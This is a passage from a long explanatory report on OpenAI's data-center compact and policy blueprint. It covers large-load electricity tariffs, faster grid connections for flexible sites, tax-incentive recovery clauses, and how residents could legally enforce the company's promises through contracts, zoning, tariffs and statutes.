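FERC has since issued a decision on data center connections, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. It has also approved a "non-firm" service for large customers in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains. Non-firm customers accept that the operator can interrupt their supply when the network lacks capacity. FERC does not regulate retail rates, so minimum bills and exit fees will still depend on the states.

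### How large is a large load?

Governments disagree widely about which customers need special rules.

| Rule or proposal | Customers covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia commission rules | New customers of 100 megawatts or more | In force since 2025 |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | New customers of 75 megawatts or more | In force, with new transmission charges due by the end of 2026 |
| New Jersey bill | New and existing data centers of 50 megawatts or more | Sent to the governor by July 1, 2026 |
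| AEP Ohio tariff | New data centers above 25 megawatts | In force since July 2025 |
| Energy Department proposal to FERC | Transmission customers above 20 megawatts | FERC has issued a decision on data center connections |

The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) mentions a far lower figure, 500,000 kilowatt-hours a year, as a common definition of a large energy user. One rack of AI chips drawing 120 kilowatts would use twice that. Georgia's threshold is so high that it would exclude a 90-megawatt data center, which uses as much power as 72,000 homes.

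The research that Martucci describes found that the average threshold has risen since early 2025. A high threshold spares ordinary factories from rules meant for AI sites, but it also gives developers a reason to split a project to stay below it. A commission can prevent that by counting all the buildings on a site together.

Unlike OpenAI's compact, the New Jersey bill covers data centers that already exist, as Lutz (2026) reports in *New Jersey lawmakers send data center tariff bill to governor*. But a New Jersey tariff can't charge the data centers in other PJM states that helped push up New Jersey's electricity bills.

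The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wants state legislatures, rather than commissions, to assign costs by law to data centers that can use more than 20 megawatts. It points to a bill proposed in Georgia, SB 34, that would keep the cost of serving data centers out of other customers' rates. A statute gives a utility less room to negotiate than Georgia's current rules do, but legislators would have to write a formula that works for every future project, and they can't correct mistakes as easily as a commission can.

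### Easier connections for flexible sites

Large customers often wait years for a grid connection because the utility has to make sure it can supply them when demand peaks. Suppose a utility has 700 megawatts to spare at the peak. A 1,000-megawatt data center would have to wait for a new power plant. If it agreed to cut its use by 31% at the peak, as OpenAI has in Georgia, it would need only 690 megawatts then and could connect now.

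The utility would sell more power without building anything, so other customers' bills could fall too. But the data center would take 690 of the 700 spare megawatts. A factory that applied earlier and can't shut down on hot afternoons might have to wait. Whether that is fair depends on how the utility treats customers already in line and what the data center pays to get ahead of them.

OpenAI is preparing to use such rules. It launched the Grid Protectors Program three days before it published the blueprint. Through the program, it will work with utilities and regulators on arrangements to reduce demand at its future sites, using its Georgia contract as the model.

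Utilities may be the main obstacle. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) argues for giving data centers faster access if they run and pay for their power in ways that benefit all ratepayers. Pomerantz, a writer who follows the utility industry, expects investor-owned utilities to resist at least as much as developers, because a customer who makes a new power plant unnecessary also takes away the utility's profit on it. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) also lists the utility profit model among the factors complicating new rules for large customers.

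Pomerantz also worries that developers who can't get a grid connection will build off the grid. He cites reports that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt data center in West Texas that would run on its own off-grid gas plants, about 30 miles from a smaller one that Microsoft is developing with Chevron. Off-grid sites avoid large-load tariffs and contribute nothing to the shared cost of the grid, but they still compete with households for gas.

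### What OpenAI wants from Congress

A transmission line that crosses state borders may need permits from each state and several federal agencies, which can easily take ten years. Faster approval would help OpenAI directly, since most of the Pike County project depends on power plants and lines that don't exist yet. It could also lower household electricity prices by letting cheap power reach more places. How much households gain depends on who pays for the lines, so faster approval needs to be paired with the cost rules.

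The tax proposal would reverse part of a law that President Trump signed in July 2025. That law ended the main federal credits for wind and solar projects that start construction after July 4, 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. The investment credit had typically covered 30% of a project's cost. At that rate, taxpayers would contribute $300 million to a $1 billion solar farm built to supply a data center.

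That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to pay the full cost of its electricity. The company would pay its supplier's full price, but the subsidy would have lowered that price. There is still a reasonable case for the credits, because they would go to any developer of clean power and new plants lower the market price for everyone. Households would then pay a little more in taxes and perhaps less for electricity.

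Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November, so a bill to restore the credits has a better chance of passing than it did a year ago. But Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

*White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026) reports that members of Congress also moved to write ratepayer protections into law in July, the same week the White House expanded its voluntary pledge. The blueprint directs its request on cost rules mainly to state commissions, which have more direct control over what data centers pay.

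### Tax breaks, secrecy and local suppliers

The blueprint asks states and towns to publish the terms of the tax incentives they offer, attach measurable commitments to them, and be able to recover the money if the commitments aren't met. Suppose a county gives up $20 million a year in taxes in return for 200 permanent jobs, and the data center employs only 120 people. A proportional recovery clause would return 40% of the benefit, or $8 million a year. Without a specific number of jobs in the agreement, the county would have nothing to enforce. A forecast that combines construction and permanent jobs, like OpenAI's for Georgia, would be of little use for setting that number.

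*Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, recommends a stricter rule, under which governments would offer tax breaks only with proof that a data center brings a net economic benefit. Recovering money from a developer that breaks its promises doesn't help if the deal would have been bad even with the promises kept. In the example, the county might have paid $100,000 a year for each job even if the developer had delivered all 200.

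The same paper says that publicly available tariffs should govern all rates and terms for utilities' large customers, which would have ruled out OpenAI's secret contract with Georgia Power. OpenAI asks for public terms when a government gives a developer a tax break, but the published accounts of the blueprint mention no such request for electricity contracts, which can involve more money than the tax breaks. Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 commission proceedings on data center rates and, partly because of secret contracts, came away skeptical of utilities' assurances that other customers don't pay the costs of serving data centers.

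OpenAI's proposed limits on nondisclosure agreements resemble those in its compact. A law would help more than a voluntary promise because the developers who most want secrecy are the least likely to give it up on their own. But if lawmakers copied the compact's broad exceptions, much of the secrecy could continue.

The proposals on suppliers and training are cheaper and less controversial. A local electrical contractor who learns a year ahead that a site will need 50 more electricians has time to hire and train them, but with only a month's notice, the job will go to a national firm. A hiring forecast also helps a community college decide which courses to offer.

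### What changed since OpenAI's earlier papers

OpenAI's earlier policy papers were mostly about what government could do for AI companies. OpenAI (2024) proposed special economic zones with faster permits, a national transmission program modeled on the 1956 interstate highway act, and government commitments to buy energy to reduce risk for private investors. It presented these measures as part of a race with China. The paper suggested one condition on state subsidies, that a share of the new computing power go to public universities, but it did not propose protecting people's electricity bills.

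*Electrons Are Destiny*, from September 2025, introduced the idea of quicker connections for flexible data centers, which OpenAI said would help keep rates low by avoiding new construction. It also asked the federal government to guarantee loans so that AI companies could buy American-made chips, and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government prioritize certain orders, to obtain turbines and transformers. Both are in short supply, so giving AI companies priority could make utilities wait longer to replace old equipment.

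A month later, OpenAI (2025) told the White House that a shortage of electricity threatened America's lead in AI, noting that the US had added 51 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 while China had added 429. Latitude Media's *OpenAI pushes the White House to invest in the grid* describes OpenAI's requests, including a wider tax credit, grants and loans for industries such as copper and electrical steel, and shorter timelines for certifications under the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act.

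| Proposal | November 2024 | September–October 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build transmission faster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Easier connection for flexible sites | — | Yes | Yes |
| Federal loans, guarantees or purchase commitments | Yes | Yes | — |
| Large customers cover their costs and post assurances | — | — | Yes |
| Limits on secrecy agreements | — | — | Yes |
| Public terms and recovery clauses for tax incentives | — | — | Yes |

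(A dash means that the earlier papers, or press accounts of the 2026 blueprint, don't mention the proposal.)

The last three rows are a real change, since OpenAI is now asking governments to restrict what developers can do. A review published by ACEEE, an energy-efficiency research group, finds that governments across the country are already doing this by tying tax incentives to measurable benefits, making voluntary environmental standards binding, and requiring large customers to pay the costs they add.

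The review also lists moratoriums while officials study a project's effects, a trend that OpenAI has not taken up. Neither EconoTimes nor Deutscher reports that the blueprint supports moratoriums or giving residents a vote on whether a data center gets built. The proposals cover how developers should build, so they offer little to the voters who banned data centers in November.

### Who would gain from uniform rules?

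The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that residents can't choose who builds next to them, and one company's compact doesn't protect a town where another company builds. Common rules would also make it harder for developers to play states and utilities off against each other. Martin and Peskoe found that big technology companies had repeatedly told regulators they might invest elsewhere if rates were unfavorable. Wiseman and McHale (2026), in a law article on governing the grid, call for standards that assign large loads the costs they cause, and say the responsible institutions aren't adapting quickly enough.

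OpenAI would gain too. It has already accepted a minimum bill and supply cuts in Georgia, so a rule imposing them on its competitors would cost it little there. A company with rich backers can also post $561 million in collateral much more easily than a small developer that builds first and looks for a tenant afterward. Some of those small developers are the speculators the rules are supposed to discourage, but others may have sound projects and no bank willing to guarantee them.

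The cost rules would also burden big companies, however. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the opponents of AEP Ohio's tariff, which they considered unfair to data centers. OpenAI, which is still losing billions of dollars a quarter, would pay more for collateral than they would. The rules would also bind Oracle, SB Energy and the other companies that build sites for OpenAI, which would presumably pass some of the expense on to it in rent. OpenAI is therefore asking for rules that would cost it money and help residents at the sites its own compact leaves out.

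The request for faster connections is different, because OpenAI benefits from it whether or not ratepayers do. A state could adopt it within months but spend years fighting over cost allocation. Data centers would then arrive sooner, under the old rules about who pays. Lawmakers can avoid this by following Pomerantz's suggestion to offer faster connections only to developers who accept the payment terms.

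## Who can make OpenAI keep its promises?

A lawsuit to enforce the national compact would probably fail. OpenAI wrote it alone and asked for nothing in return, so it is closer to a company policy than a contract. Its promises become enforceable when somebody writes them into a legally binding document, such as a tax agreement, a zoning approval, an electricity contract or a law. The electricity promise has made the most progress toward this, in Georgia, but enforcement there is up to Georgia Power and the state commission.

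### Is the compact a contract?

American courts generally enforce a promise when each side has given something for it. Without that exchange, they sometimes still enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and lost money. An electrician who hired 20 apprentices because OpenAI had forecast years of work might make that argument if OpenAI canceled the site. She would probably lose, because courts look for a definite promise and a forecast isn't one. OpenAI's pledge to "prioritize" low-water cooling isn't definite either.

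The list of commitments in OpenAI's announcement, which Slashdot reproduces, includes independent noise studies but no outside auditor for the annual reports. It also includes no penalty for breaking a promise and no limit on OpenAI's freedom to revise the terms. Companies can usually change a voluntary policy whenever they like, and OpenAI's January promise about other people's electricity prices is already missing from the November list.

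OpenAI says residents should have "a way to hold developers accountable" and commits to providing one at the campuses it owns and operates. It has not chosen a means of enforcement, and the local compacts are the obvious place to include one.

OpenAI's corporate form won't help residents much. The company, whose full name Deutscher gives as OpenAI Group PBC, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct as well as those of shareholders. But OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty.

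Consumer protection law offers a limited way to enforce OpenAI's promises. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that mislead the public. Breaking a promise usually counts as deception only if the company never meant to keep it, but publishing a water-use figure it knows is false could also count. The annual reports therefore matter legally as well as politically, because they contain factual claims that people can check.

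Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued Nike in 1998 over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that false advertising law could apply to such statements, and Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million, which went to a workplace monitoring group. California voters later limited such suits to people who had lost money or property, so a data center's neighbor who was misled but lost neither would struggle to bring one.

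### What could bind the company?

The table lists the instruments from weakest to strongest, but the order is approximate because a carefully written contract can protect people better than a vague law.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Usual remedy | Can residents read the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | Nobody, unless it is deceptive | Bad publicity | Yes |
| Unsigned local compact | Probably nobody | Bad publicity, less goodwill at the next approval | Yes |
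| Signed community benefits agreement | The groups or governments that signed | Court order or damages | Usually |
| Tax agreement | The city, county or state | Withheld or repaid tax breaks | Usually, once signed |
| Zoning condition | The local government, sometimes neighbors | Fines, stop-work orders, refusal to let a building open | Yes |
| Utility contract | The utility | Minimum bills, exit fees, collateral | Often only in part |
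| Commission-approved tariff | The utility and the commission | The same, on terms the utility can't privately waive | Yes |
| Statute | A state agency or attorney general, and residents if the law allows | Fines and court orders | Yes |

Deutscher reports that OpenAI will publish each local compact. Publication lets residents read the terms but doesn't give them any rights. A compact is more like a contract if the county and OpenAI both sign it and each takes on obligations.

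OpenAI's promise of $80 million to Effingham County shows why a signed contract matters. Suppose OpenAI spreads the payments evenly over 25 years but stops after five, leaving $64 million unpaid. The county could sue for that money if it had a signed contract, but could only complain if all it had was a published promise.

A community benefits agreement is a contract between a developer and local groups, sometimes with the city as a party. The groups usually agree to support the project, or at least not to fight it, in exchange for the developer's promises. Residents who didn't sign generally can't sue to enforce it unless the agreement gives them that right.

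Breaking a promise needs to cost OpenAI more than keeping it. Suppose an agreement charges the company $10,000 for every night a site exceeds its noise limit, and quieter fans would cost $5 million. The site could exceed the limit for 500 nights before the payments matched the cost of the fans. A court order to fix the problem, or a charge that rises the longer the noise continues, would be more useful to the neighbors.

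Somebody also has to want to enforce the agreement. The developer of Atlantic Yards in Brooklyn signed a community benefits agreement in 2005 that called for an independent compliance monitor, but never hired one. Under a later agreement with New York State, the developer owed $2,000 a month for each affordable apartment it had not finished by the end of May 2025. It was 876 apartments short, which came to about $1.75 million a month. The state's development agency held off collecting while it looked for a new developer. A county that depends on one company for much of its tax revenue could easily hold off too.

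### Tax agreements and the Foxconn case

A tax agreement gives the government something to withhold if a company breaks its promises. The best-known test of this was in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where Microsoft is now building data centers for OpenAI on land once meant for Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer.

In 2017, Foxconn promised to invest $10 billion in a factory for display screens and create 13,000 jobs. Wisconsin offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits, or about $219,000 per job. But under the contract, Foxconn would receive the credits only after it had hired people and spent money, and it had to meet a minimum number of jobs each year. Foxconn needed at least 260 qualifying employees at the end of 2018 and had 113. For 2019 it needed 520, and the state's economic development agency counted 281. In October 2020 the agency refused to pay because Foxconn had hired too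 few people and was not building the factory described in the contract.

Wisconsin and Foxconn signed a smaller deal in 2021 that offered up to $80 million in credits, or about $55,000 per job, if Foxconn created 1,454 jobs and invested $672 million. Foxconn earned about $29 million in credits for its hiring and investment in 2020.

Wisconsin recovered nothing from Foxconn under the first contract's enforcement terms because it had paid Foxconn nothing. This was the contract's main strength, because if Wisconsin had paid the credits in advance, it would have had to recover them from a company that could dispute the job count in court for years.

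The village and county had less protection. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land, water lines and sewers before it was clear what Foxconn would build. Their agreement did require Foxconn to pay property tax from 2023 as if its development were worth at least $1.4 billion. At an assumed tax rate of 2%, that guarantees $28 million a year. This was a sensible term that gave the village money to repay its debts. But it did not help the dozens of homeowners who had sold their homes to make way for the factory, some under threat of compulsory purchase.

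OpenAI's compact has no equivalent of either term. OpenAI promises to publish a jobs forecast and report on hiring, but no payment depends on the result. In Effingham County, such terms would fit best in the property tax agreement. The county could phase in the tax break as OpenAI fills permanent jobs, and set a minimum tax payment in case the campus ends up smaller than planned.

### What zoning can and can't do

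Zoning conditions are well suited to enforcing the promises about noise, construction and cooling. A local government can approve a project on the condition that the developer meets a noise limit or uses a particular cooling system, and can later refuse to let a building open if the developer hasn't complied. The conditions usually stay with the land, so they would still apply if OpenAI sold the campus and leased it back.

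A town or county can only set conditions that address the effects of the project, so it can't use them to set electricity rates. In many states it also can't legally trade a zoning vote for money. Where state law allows, lawyers put payments into a separate development agreement that both sides sign.

Effingham County had less leverage than many places because the land was already zoned for industry. Officials could still review the site plan, and they used that review to get a longer earth bank. If the bank is on the approved plan, the county can require it whether or not OpenAI mentions it in a local compact.

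### Following the electricity promise to a contract

OpenAI's promise to pay for grid upgrades has to be written into several documents before it protects households. In July, OpenAI told Effingham residents that it would pay "the full cost of the infrastructure and electric-service costs" needed to serve the site, but this was still only a statement.

OpenAI's promise became enforceable, at least in part, when it signed its contract with Georgia Power. If OpenAI doesn't pay, Georgia Power can demand the minimum bills and, if OpenAI leaves, the termination payments. But if these amounts are too low, OpenAI could pay everything it owes and still leave costs for other customers, including households, who didn't sign the contract and can't sue to change it.

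Households' protection comes from the state commission, which regulates Georgia Power but has no direct authority over OpenAI. In the rate case due in 2028, the commission can refuse to let the utility charge households for costs that belong to large customers. It can also hold the utility to the promises in August's joint statement. Georgia Power's shareholders would then bear the loss, so the utility has a good reason to make OpenAI pay.

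A rate case also shows whether a customer has paid for an upgrade. If OpenAI pays the full $100 million up front for the substation and lines described in the first section, the utility records the payment as a customer's contribution and adds nothing to its rate base. Households then avoid the $9.5 million in depreciation and return that customers would otherwise owe in the first year. If OpenAI contributes only $60 million, the remaining $40 million enters the rate base and adds $3.8 million to that year's charges. OpenAI might cover that amount through its monthly bills, but other customers would then depend on OpenAI staying.

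Georgia Power filed the signed contract as a trade secret, so residents can't check its price or collateral. They can read the commission's rules, the joint statement and whatever Georgia Power includes in its public summary. Groups that formally join a rate case can often see confidential records if they agree not to disclose them, but this helps organizations with lawyers and accountants more than it helps individual residents who want to know what OpenAI pays.

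The Saline site in Michigan raised the same problem. OpenAI says the arrangement with the utility DTE is designed not to affect existing customers' rates. Michigan's commission conditionally approved DTE's contracts for the site in December 2025 without a full hearing. Attorney General Dana Nessel objected, partly because DTE had blacked out much of the contracts. Residents also worry about the project's effect on the local grid and water supply, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs*.

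A public tariff avoids much of this secrecy. Anyone can read AEP Ohio's terms for data centers. The utility must charge the rates on file unless the commission approves an exception, so it can't quietly offer one customer a better deal. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, a state office that represents households, can challenge the utility before the commission.

The tariff sets only some of what SB Energy has to pay for in Pike County. OpenAI has publicly promised that SB Energy, the developer, will pay to upgrade the grid, including any new lines. Federal regulators oversee most transmission charges in the region, so this promise will become enforceable only when SB Energy signs agreements that name the upgrades and make it responsible for them. A household that ended up paying for the upgrades would have no contract with either company.

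A statute could close some of these gaps. For example, it could require utilities to publish the main terms of their contracts, or let residents sue over a broken commitment. It would also apply to developers that have made no commitments. A later legislature could weaken the statute, but only in public, whereas OpenAI and a utility could renegotiate a confidential contract with no outside scrutiny except from the commission's staff.

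### How have people responded?

The critics Sataua interviewed talked mostly about the new name. Adamson thinks a new name works best after the product has improved, which is only indirectly relevant to enforcement. For a data center, that would mean producing the meter readings and signed agreements before the advertising.

Consumer and environmental groups in Georgia have focused on the electricity contract, which can be enforced. Before the national compact was released, Georgia Watch complained that the August letter was "full of 'ifs'", while the Georgia Conservation Voters were more hopeful. Both groups expect the outcome to depend on what the commissioners do in 2028. The compact doesn't need approval from utility regulators, because OpenAI addressed it to the public and a commission acts on what a utility files.

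Elected officials who campaigned against data centers want conditions that developers can't withdraw. Free Press Journal describes opposition to data centers as a central part of Hinojosa's campaign in Texas. Her proposals would make protections a condition of building, which puts the state in a much stronger position than relying on a company's report after the site opens. Officials have little reason to accept less, since about three-quarters of voters in the ABC News Voter Poll opposed new data centers in their communities, and about six in ten of those voting in House races said AI was bad for society.

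OpenAI also has a political problem with some of the people it needs to persuade. Mullick reports that when reporters asked about skepticism toward the company, Lehane, who worked in the Clinton administration, pointed to his experience in the Democratic Party. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $1 million to President Trump's inaugural committee, and Brockman gave $25 million to a super PAC aligned with Trump. Democrats who distrust the company will probably want its commitments in writing.

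OpenAI says voluntary promises are a start and public rules should follow. Deutscher reports that the company wants lawmakers to make some of its commitments mandatory. Uday Ruddarraju, OpenAI's chief technology officer for computing, made a similar case to Governor Abbott in August, writing that AI infrastructure should "operate with transparency and accountability." He said OpenAI looked forward to working with the legislature, the utility commission and others "to make that commitment real."

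This is a good argument for legislation, since a law would apply to every developer, but a weaker reason for leaving OpenAI's own promises unenforceable in the meantime. The company could sign each local compact as a contract with the county, hire an outside auditor for the annual reports, and agree in advance what it will pay if it falls short. It could also ask utilities to publish more of its contracts. OpenAI has already promised an independent annual audit in Georgia, and it says the Ohio community compact will contain "specific, public measures," which are much easier to enforce than general principles.

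OpenAI might reasonably fear that a binding compact would invite lawsuits over trivial failures, especially from opponents who want to stop a project. Contracts commonly address this by giving a company notice of a problem and time to fix it, perhaps 60 days, before anyone can sue. They can also reserve the largest payments for serious or repeated failures.

Residents have more leverage over OpenAI before construction than after it. A county can delay an approval while it negotiates, but it will hesitate to close a finished data center that pays for much of its budget. Effingham County has one more site plan review to complete, and OpenAI plans to start construction in early 2027. If the county wants the Georgia Community Compact to be a contract, it should ask OpenAI to sign it before then.
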